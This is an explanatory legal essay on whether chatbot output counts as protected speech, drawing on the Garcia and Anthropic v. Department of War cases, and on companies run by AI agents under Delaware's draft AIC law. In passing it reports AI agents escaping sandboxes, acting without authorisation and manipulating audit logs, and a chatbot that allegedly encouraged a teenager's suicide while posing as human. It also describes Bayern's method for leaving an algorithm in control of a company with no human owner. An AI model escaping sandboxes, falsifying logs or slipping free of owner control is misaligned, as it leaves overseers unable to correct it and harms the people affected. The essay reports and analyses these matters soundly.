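*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a company as a structure of rights and duties among individuals who already exist. Story's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College* decision likewise defined a corporation as "a collection of individuals" whose powers must be exercised through its human members. A company with no human owners might still employ people or hold money for them, and a court could protect their interests. If it had no such people either, the argument would fail, because rights derived from individuals would have no one to protect.

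Part of the contract argument might still apply to AI systems. Marshall let the trustees enforce the donors' bargain although the donors no longer had any interest in the property. If someone left a fortune to a foundation run by an AI system, a court could protect the terms of the gift. An entity that had built up its own funds would have no human founder whose bargain a court could enforce. It would itself have to be able to make a binding contract with the state, and the state could reserve the power to change the terms.

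Listener-based protection would extend most easily to speech that no human chose, because voters can learn from an argument whoever or whatever produced it. But human managers chose what the companies in *Bellotti* wanted to publish, and people made the film in *Citizens United*, so neither case required the Court to decide whether speech that no human chose is protected. The protection would also cover only speech, so a legislature could still refuse to let the entity own a bank account.

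## When an AI system's output counts as a company's speech

A chatbot has no rights of its own, but the US Constitution may still protect what it produces. This would happen if courts treated the output as speech that a company may publish or that customers may receive, and no legislature would have to act first. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies have a constitutional right to free speech.
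2. The First Amendment protects speech for the sake of listeners as well as speakers.
3. The output of an AI system is speech.
4. A government that restricts this output must therefore justify the restriction under the First Amendment.

*Bellotti* and *Citizens United* support the first two premises, and a company may need only one of them, since it can rely on either its own right to speak or its customers' right to listen. If courts accept the third premise, which is the disputed one, a law that restricts an AI system's output because of its content will usually have to pass strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail that test. Lawsuits between private parties can raise the same issue, because the Supreme Court has since 1964 treated damages awarded for speech as a restriction by the state.

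### Speech without a human speaker

A listener can have First Amendment rights even if the speaker has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court did not need to decide whether a foreign publisher had First Amendment rights, because the American addressee had them.

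Law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton applied this kind of reasoning to machines in *Siri-ously?* (2016), and developed it with Margot Kaminski in *Siri-ously 2.0* (2017). They asked whether anything in free speech law would exclude "strong AI", hypothetical machines that can really think, and found surprisingly few barriers. Two of the usual reasons for protecting speech are that it informs voters and helps people find the truth, and neither requires a human speaker. A third reason, that governments cannot be trusted to decide what people may hear, applies equally when a machine produces the words. The idea that speech expresses the speaker's own personality fits machines less well, but courts have not made it a condition of protection.

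The three professors left room for regulating AI systems. They argued that if the law protects speech because it benefits listeners, the state has a reason to act when machine speech deceives or manipulates them. Their finding that judges wrote few barriers against nonhuman speakers also proves less than it seems to, because hardly any such speakers, apart from companies, had come to court.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

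The first major test came from a death in Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters, celebrities and characters they design. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also used a chatbot described as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

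According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son had his phone taken away by his parents in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) explains.

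Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and supplied computing services. She claimed, among other things, that they had negligently released a defective product and failed to warn of its dangers. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Courthouse News reported that they cited earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Character Technologies' lawyers wrote, in a passage Ehrett quotes, that the First Amendment protects "speech, not just human speakers". Their main argument was that users had a right to receive the chatbots' words.

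On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. A litigant normally cannot assert somebody else's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. In the 1970s, for example, a beer vendor was allowed to argue on behalf of young men and successfully challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

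But users have a First Amendment right to receive the output only if it is speech. The defendants compared their chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected in 2011. Conway replied that the Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, and that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) did the same. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

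#### Justice Barrett's question

Conway relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The majority thought that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed, and Barrett agreed. If a platform's staff decide to exclude a particular opinion and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice. But Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice at all when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to work out which posts those are.

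She did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. The comparison is imperfect because Barrett was discussing removing other people's posts, while a Character.AI chatbot produces new sentences in the voice of a fictional character. In that respect its output is closer to a novel or a game, although a person writes the dialogue in a novel and nobody at Character Technologies wrote the reply that Sewell received.

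#### How the case ended

Supporters of broad free speech rights criticised the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it unfortunate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, called Conway's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and urged immediate review. The parties agreed to settle on confidential terms in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

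The order therefore binds no other judge, and it was only a preliminary ruling. Conway held only that the defendants had not yet shown that chatbot output is protected, and they could have tried again with evidence about how their staff shaped the characters. Ehrett expects free speech law to develop in the companies' favour.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In May 2026 Quartz described an ongoing dispute over whether forcing a company to build tools it finds unconscionable is compelled speech. The First Amendment stops the government from making people say things as well as from silencing them. The case is *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), though Quartz describes it rather loosely.

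The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought Claude unsafe. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the exceptions, and said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. After Anthropic publicly refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" instead of using the act. The department made this designation under two statutes, one of which requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

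In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. According to her order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, everyone accepted that the department could stop buying Claude. The dispute was over whether it could also punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the department's position. Lin called such punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her final judgment of 27 August again favoured Anthropic. It protected the company's public statements about surveillance and weapons, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. People at Anthropic had made those statements, so Lin did not have to decide whether Claude's output was speech.

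The compelled-speech argument came mainly from Anthropic's supporters. In a brief quoted by Reason, FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and others called Claude "fundamentally expressive" and objected that the government wanted to change what the model "must and may say, analyze, and refuse". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that joined the brief, argued on its website that developing a language model involves many expressive choices, so the government may not force a company to rewrite one. EFF attributed a similar argument to Anthropic, but *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026), a guest post on a legal blog, treats compelled speech as an argument the company left out.

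The facts also fit compelled speech less well than Quartz suggests. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer said that the department had never asked for a special model and wanted only to use the existing one without outside limits, according to Parloff's live report, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A customer who rejects a seller's terms of use is not obviously making the seller speak. The compelled-speech argument would have been much stronger if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude.

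On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He also pointed out that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the statute to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its restrictions.

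In the supporters' brief, FIRE and Cato describe Claude's refusals as an expression of the company's values, while Katsas's opinion describes them as a reason to worry that a piece of military equipment might not work. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court that had to choose between them would decide much of how the First Amendment applies to AI.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to hear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

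### Nobody chose the words

Salib, who with Goldstein proposed private-law rights for AI systems, rejects the argument that their output is protected speech. According to Quartz's summary, he argues that no one expresses themselves when a generative AI system produces text, because the company does not know what the system will produce, the user is asking rather than speaking, and the system has no First Amendment rights.

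An improvised play is speech even though the theatre does not choose the lines in advance, because an actor chooses each line as she says it. A chatbot's company does not choose the chatbot's words in advance either, but no person chooses them as the chatbot produces them.

The companies' defenders reply that people make expressive choices earlier, when they design the model. Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* makes this argument. Özden points to Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which developers write down principles for the model to follow. If a state ordered Anthropic to replace those principles with the state's own, Anthropic could say that the state was rewriting a statement of the company's values. The argument is weaker for a company that simply trains its chatbot to keep people talking.

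Özden compares Anthropic's position with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. But both sides had agreed that the sites would be expressive, so the Court never had to decide what makes a commercial product expressive. In an AI case, that question would probably be the main dispute. Even if designing a model is expressive, not every sentence the model produces is necessarily the company's speech.

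Listener-based protection avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on who meant the words. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacies' prescription records, and wrote that creating and spreading information is speech. Such records do not express anyone's personality. Listener-based protection must still have some limit, because a walker can learn from dark clouds that rain is coming, even though the clouds are not speech.

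Salib's objection is more convincing in some cases than in others. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, it would be controlling what its residents could read about their government, and it would be strange if that were lawful merely because no human had chosen each sentence. The objection is stronger in a case like *Garcia*, where a mother wanted compensation for an injury and nobody was trying to suppress an idea. Nobody meant to say those words to her son, which is a good reason to doubt that damages would silence anyone.

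### Chatbots as products

A court can also treat a chatbot as a product, which makes its manufacturer strictly liable for injuries caused by defects. American courts generally do not apply this rule to ideas and words, and have refused, for instance, to treat the contents of violent video games as defective products. But the medium that delivers the words can be a product. Conway cited a Florida case in which an app from the taxi company Lyft allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. The trial judge held that the app was a product because the complaint was about its design, not any idea it expressed.

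Conway divided Garcia's claims in the same way. She treated Character.AI as a product where the harm came from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, a way to report problems, or a filter for indecent content, but not where it came from ideas or expressions within the app. She let the product claims go ahead.

This approach lets many lawsuits proceed without settling whether output is speech, but design and speech are hard to separate in some cases, because changing a language model's design usually changes its output. Garcia also complained that the company had designed its characters to imitate human habits, including stuttering and sounds like "Uhm". Conway counted this as a design choice. But the stutter appears to the user as text, and a novelist who gives a character a stutter is making an expressive choice.

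A legislature can adopt the product approach by statute. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was still in committee in November 2026 (Giella 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Ehrett also favours treating AI systems as products. But classifying them this way would not settle the constitutional question, because newspapers are products too, and a state could not avoid the First Amendment by classifying them as consumer goods.

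### Rights that belong to the audience

If protection exists for listeners, a company that relies on it is asserting its customers' right. The company's and customers' interests usually coincide, as when the beer vendor and the young men both wanted the sale. In *Garcia* they did not, because the company used its users' rights to resist a claim brought partly on behalf of the estate of Sewell, who was the listener. The best defence of Conway's decision to let the company assert those rights is that other users might have lost something if the app had changed.

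The listeners' interests also limit what the company can claim. The Supreme Court gave advertising constitutional protection in 1976 because consumers benefit from information about prices. It let states continue to ban misleading advertisements because those don't benefit consumers. Garcia alleged that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people. A rule against chatbots pretending to be human, or to hold a therapist's licence, would help users judge what they were reading, so a company relying on its listeners' interests would have a weak argument against it.

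A company that claims the output as its own speech has a stronger case against such rules. It could object to any law that dictated what its model must say, including one requiring chatbots to give a helpline number when users talk about suicide. The compelled-speech argument that Anthropic's supporters used to defend its safeguards could also protect another company that refused to install any. Courts allow some compulsory factual disclosures in commerce, so a simple helpline notice might survive, but a requirement to retrain a model would be much harder to defend.

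### What a company would win

A clear victory for a company in a higher court would make it much harder for governments to restrict AI output about politics, religion or medicine, but some output could still be unlawful. The First Amendment largely does not protect defamation, fraud or true threats, whoever commits them, and courts sometimes uphold laws that burden protected speech. In 2025, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages.

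Ehrett calls the link to corporate speech "the cleanest and most straightforward path to de facto AI personhood". He warns that because AI systems act through code, developers could claim that everything the systems do is speech, and so escape ordinary regulation. That claim goes too far, because the First Amendment has never protected fraud just because it is carried out through words. Similarly, an AI agent that empties a customer's bank account is not expressing an opinion, even if it requests the transfer in text.

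A company that claims in court that its chatbot's output is its own speech can also weaken its defense under Section 230, a federal statute from 1996 that protects internet companies from most lawsuits over content that somebody else provided. The company will find it difficult to argue in another case that the output came from somebody else.

Ehrett is right that this path is easier than the others, since it needs no new statute and no finding about consciousness. But "personhood" is a misleading name for the result. Conway noted in her order that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 case about Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. The owners argued that the city violated free speech by requiring a business licence. The appeals court declined to consider Blackie's own right to speak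 because he was not a person.

If a company won a ruling that its chatbot's output was protected speech, the chatbot itself would still have no more right to speak than Blackie the talking cat. Anthropic could persuade a court that Claude's output is expressive and retire the model the next day. Character Technologies settled the *Garcia* case, giving up the chance of a ruling that its chatbots' output was speech.

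## Companies run by AI systems

An AI system that makes a company's decisions can use the company's rights without holding any itself. Through the company, it can rent a shop or open a bank account, which free speech protection for a chatbot's words would not let it do. Since April 2026, for example, an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna hires the staff, sets prices and decides what to stock, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The shop is an experiment, and the people behind it can presumably replace Luna at any time.

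### Taking the humans out of a company

Company law usually requires a human in a senior role. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. An American limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, can run it almost however they like under an operating agreement, a private contract that sets the company's internal rules. But according to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not form an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

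Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, suggests that the law could make a self-aware AI system a legal person, which could then serve as a director or manager in its own right. Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, had described in 2014 a method that he thought needed no new law:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
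3. She transfers to the company the money, computers and software rights that the algorithm needs.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members and the agreement still in force.

Suppose the algorithm rents out computer storage. After the founder leaves, the company still owns the servers and has contracts with its customers. The algorithm has no rights of its own, but no owner remains to overrule it, sell the business or withdraw the profits. Kurki suggested that a company's personhood might become an AI system's own if the system had this kind of complete and irrevocable control.

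The legal dispute is about the founder's resignation. In 2006 a national drafting body wrote a model LLC statute for the states. It dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern pointed out that the statute lists the rules an operating agreement may not change, and that the 90-day rule is not on the list. The founder could therefore write an agreement under which the company continues without members. In 2018 Matthew Scherer rejected this reading and argued that existing LLC law does not give AI systems a route to something like personhood.

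Scherer is probably right about what legislatures intended. A grace period of 90 days makes sense if a sole owner dies and her heirs need time to take over, but it would be an odd way to authorise companies with no owners. But under Delaware's LLC statute, judges must give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, and the operating agreement can set a different period for finding a new member, so a lawyer might set one of 100 years. No American court appears to have ruled on the question.

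Bayern also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, with the same algorithm in charge of both. Each would then have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply, even though no human would own either company.

A clinic at Brooklyn Law School planned something similar, an "AI DAO LLC" named after decentralised autonomous organisations, which people run largely through software on a blockchain. It would have worked as an invention engine, like Thaler's DABUS. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) concedes that the plan's viability is uncertain because jurisdictions differ.

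### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who studies bankruptcy and companies, accepted Bayern's conclusion in a 2018 article and found it alarming. He called companies without human controllers "algorithmic entities" and expected them to be most successful in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison that deters human criminals would not deter an algorithm. A registered company would also give the algorithm a name under which to trade and build up wealth, and its customers might never learn that no human was in charge.

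LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop AI systems from running companies. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to another state or country within days. States also compete for registration fees, so a state that banned algorithmic entities would lose business to one that allowed them.

American governments still know little about who controls companies. In 2021 Congress required most companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. Banks are a better check because they usually have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its account. A company without such a person might have to rely on cryptocurrency. LoPucki's prediction about crime is more speculative. A fraudster can already hide behind an ordinary shell company and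 keep the proceeds, whereas under Bayern's method she would have to give up control of them.

### One state's rule across the country

Daniel Gervais and John Nay drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same law in *Science* in 2023. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises their argument that in several states, nothing in the law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. One such state might be enough, because under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's governance follows the law of the state where it was formed, wherever it operates.

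Suppose Nevada allowed LLCs to continue without members, and one run by an algorithm did business in Ohio. If somebody in Ohio disputed the algorithm's authority to run the company, an Ohio court would normally apply Nevada law. Most states' LLC statutes also use the law of the state of formation to decide whether a company's owners must pay its debts.

The doctrine would let a company without humans exist across the country, but it covers only the company's internal arrangements. Ohio law would usually decide whether the company had defrauded an Ohio customer or injured an Ohio pedestrian. Ohio could also require the company to register and get licences before doing business there, and its courts might refuse to apply a Nevada rule that conflicted with a strong Ohio policy.

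The LLC spread mainly because other states copied Wyoming, which created the form in 1977. For years lawyers doubted that courts elsewhere would respect the limited liability of an LLC's owners, but by the late 1990s every state had its own LLC statute. Companies run by software could spread in the same way. Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software. Wyoming passed such a law in 2021, and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022.

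Gervais and Nay wanted to put AI systems inside companies so that the law would have somebody to hold responsible. An article on Technical.ly supports the idea, arguing that a court can order an LLC to pay damages or stop doing something, and that an AI system that had to keep its company insured would have a reason to obey the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that coherent AI agents would respond to legal liability. Its hypothetical example is a phone app that, when asked to speed up someone's internet connection, creates seventeen copies of itself, which then use agents from other developers. If one of them damaged a neighbour's router, the neighbour would find it much easier to sue a registered company than to work out which copy was to blame.

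A company would solve the problem of identification but might not change the AI system's behaviour. A fine affects a human manager who could lose her bonus or job, but it affects an AI manager only if training has led the system to protect the company's money.

### Delaware's draft

More than two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a change in the law there would matter far outside the state. In 2025 the state's legislature asked its AI Commission to design a trial of AI agents in corporate governance. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) recorded that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a separate group to work out a structure, and that a commission subcommittee would turn the group's ideas into draft legislation.

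The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox", in which to test it. Nay, who now runs the legal software firm Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in *Fortune* that July.

#### Control

An AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. An AI agent would manage the business, and the company would have exactly one member. The member could be a human or a Delaware company, but under the draft only companies could join the trial, so every AIC in the trial would belong to another company.

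The owner would keep a great deal of power and could retrain the AI agent or dissolve the AIC at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft allows only the owner to sue to enforce the company's rights.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* overstates what the draft would do, because the legal identity would belong to the company. The draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager, but the agent would have no claim against its owner, not even a claim to remain manager. The draft also reserves the legislature's power to amend or repeal the law for existing AICs, a practice states adopted after the *Dartmouth College* case.

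The draft is in some ways stricter than the law Bayern relied on. An AIC that lost its only member would dissolve, and no AIC could own another, so neither of his constructions would work. The draft still leaves a gap, because an AIC's owner could be an ordinary Delaware LLC whose operating agreement committed it to follow an algorithm. The LLC would have to name a human contact, but the draft does not require that person to control anything.

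#### Records and knowledge

The AI manager would have to document each action in a signed record. The owner would have to keep records of the trial for at least two years afterwards and show them to the state on request. The public could not see records submitted to the state, because the draft exempts them from Delaware's freedom of information law.

Many legal claims, such as fraud, depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, courts would presume that an AI agent and its company know any fact that the agent can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". They would also presume that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The presumption about knowledge could be very broad. If a model's training data included medical journals, a court might presume that an AIC selling vitamins knew of a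 rare drug interaction that hardly any human shopkeeper would know.

#### Admission, time limits and suspension

A committee with ten voting members would decide who could take part. The voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, and lawyers and AI specialists appointed by the governor. The committee could exempt applicants from particular state rules if the agency responsible for those rules agreed. It would normally have to decide within 30 days, and applicants it refused could not appeal to a court.

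The Chief Justice's membership of the committee creates a conflict because his court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the draft would send disputes over an AIC's transactions. He could send someone else to the committee, but that would not entirely remove the conflict.

AICs could trade only with companies and other organisations, not with individual consumers. Before dealing with an organisation, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary trial, that the state did not endorse it, and that it had a liability shield. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole trial up to 30 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

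The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, a breach of the rules or harm to Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal to the committee she chairs. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for example because it had too little capital.

Fasken, a Canadian law firm, describes a further safeguard in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) that would require developers to build limits into the AI agent, which would check each planned action against them. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that a lawyer would review the agent's logs. Neither requirement is in the June draft, so both may come from a later version or from rules that the committee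 would write.

### Who would pay for $5 million of harm

The draft would give an AIC's owner limited liability, as ordinary company law does. The owner could still be liable for its own misconduct. It would also be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" breach of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's registered purpose. The draft defines "willful" breaches to include those the owner should have known about.

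The remaining exception depends on capital. An AIC would need to have enough money for its line of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it would need at least that minimum in cash. The draft would let a victim argue that the AIC was merely its owner's agent or instrument only if the AIC failed these tests when it caused harm.

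Suppose an AI-run company controls the heating in an office building. The company has $100,000 in cash, no debts and no insurance. It sends a faulty instruction that causes a fire, which does $5 million of damage to the shop next door. The shopkeeper sues and wins.

If the company is an ordinary LLC, it pays $100,000 and goes out of business, and the shopkeeper is $4.9 million short. She could ask a court to disregard the company and make its owner pay, but Delaware judges rarely do so just because a company had too little money. They generally also look for fraud or similar abuse. She has a better chance if the owner was itself careless, for example by ignoring earlier faults.

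The shopkeeper might also sue the people who ran the company or built the model. Petrin notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that harm from AI can lead to claims against directors and officers as well as the company, but an AI manager has no money to pay damages. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend negligence law when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, which could make it easier to recover damages from the developer. Until courts do that, she would probably have to prove that the developer had been careless.

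If the company is an AIC, it again pays its $100,000. Whether the shopkeeper can recover more depends on which part of the draft a court puts first. Suppose the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $50,000. Before the fire, the AIC had $100,000 and owed nothing, so it passed the numerical tests. After the fire, it owes $5 million and would need more than $5,050,000 to pass them. The draft requires the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these provisions would let the shopkeeper force the owner to put in just over $4,950,000, enough to pay her in full and leave the company with its $50,000 minimum.

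But another section provides that the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. The owner would argue that the duty to add capital covers only ordinary trading losses, and that a duty to pay for every disaster would abolish limited liability. The shopkeeper would answer that the draft makes no exception for disasters and counts liabilities that are still uncertain.

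| Outcome | Owner's further payment | Shopkeeper's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC, and the owner did nothing wrong | $0 | $4.9 million |
| Ordinary LLC, and a court holds the owner liable | $4.9 million | $0 |
| AIC, and the court puts limited liability first | $0 | $4.9 million |
| AIC, and the court enforces the duty to add capital | About $4.95 million | $0 |

The drafters seem to have meant the owner to win. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who wrote most of the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. But a court would start from the statute's text, which supports the shopkeeper at least as well as the owner. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. The legislature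 could remove the doubt by adding one sentence, but it would have to choose openly whether to favor owners or victims.

The shopkeeper might win in court and still not be paid, because a large company could own the AIC through a second company with few assets. An applicant would have to prove that it was adequately capitalised, but the draft defines that phrase only for AICs, so the committee would have to decide how much money an owner needed.

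### The case for the draft and the case against it

Supporters claim that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if no American state offers a supervised legal form, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A trial would let officials watch AI-run companies while they were few, and shut down any that misbehaved.

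Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already granting AI agents access to its stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when such transactions went wrong. This example does not really support the draft, because Morgan Stanley is a regulated bank, and under ordinary contract law whoever uses a program to trade is bound by what the program does. An AIC could weaken accountability by placing a new company with limited funds between the user and the victim.

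David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a legal scholar at the University of California, expected it to provide an overly generous shield with no good justification, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez denied that the purpose was to shield anyone and said that Delaware wanted to define where liability falls. Her answer is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's explanation of why companies would take part.

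Fasken adds that what deters human managers would not restrain an AI manager. Human managers fear disgrace, dismissal and prison as well as damages, and many have a conscience. The draft does not require any human employee who could take the AI manager's place. Fasken also asks whether riskier businesses should need insurance or a guarantee from the owner. The draft requires neither, and it bans AICs only from banking. When a reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but did not think any company would try.

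Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation, including the attack on Hugging Face, made legislators more cautious. In 2025, state senator Stephanie Hansen had welcomed the trial because it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", Delaware News reported. By September 2026, she said the incidents gave her "a lot of pause", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Callahan replied that the agents had escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), while Delaware was proposing a legal sandbox.

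His distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox depends on technical control of the agent. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate their AI agent, and regulators would rely heavily on records written by the agent itself. Fasken points to reports of agents that manipulated audit logs. If an AIC's agent did the same, the state might not discover a breach in time to use its power to suspend the company. An independent system that recorded the agent's actions would answer much of this objection, but the June draft does not require one.

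Critics have also attacked how Delaware developed the plan. The Next Web noted that the official who would run the trial had announced it with the founder of a firm building the trial's framework. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, said that its work was separate from the Secretary of State's, but the commission's 2025 report described the subcommittee as refining ideas from the Secretary's group.

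The state also has a financial interest. Companies registered in Delaware provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company could bring in more. The trial would raise little, since each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. The state would gain more if the form became permanent, which she said was the aim if the trial went well. LoPucki predicted this competition for fees, although Delaware has responded with a limited trial rather than unrestricted permission.

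### Congress and the next steps

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer feared that large AI businesses and their backers could use the new type of company to avoid answering for reckless conduct. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep competitors out. He asked for documents by 9 November, including officials' "internal AI chat logs", covering the period since January 2025, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*.

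Meyer, responding five days before the midterm elections, dismissed the letter as electioneering. But Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative who thinks the liability shield would encourage companies to use riskier models, told Delaware Public Media that AI was not a partisan issue. He warned that the real danger to the state's business was that Congress might take over company law. A federal company law would override both the draft and the internal affairs doctrine.

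Comer will probably not be the one to pursue it. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so he will lose the chair in January. The incoming Democratic chairs have promised many investigations of AI companies, but nothing yet shows that they will investigate Delaware's draft.

The proposal was still a draft in early December 2026. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. In *IA Et CA* (2026), published on 3 December, Fasken expects legislators to consider it after they return in January 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, because Delaware's constitution sets that threshold for new taxes and licence fees.

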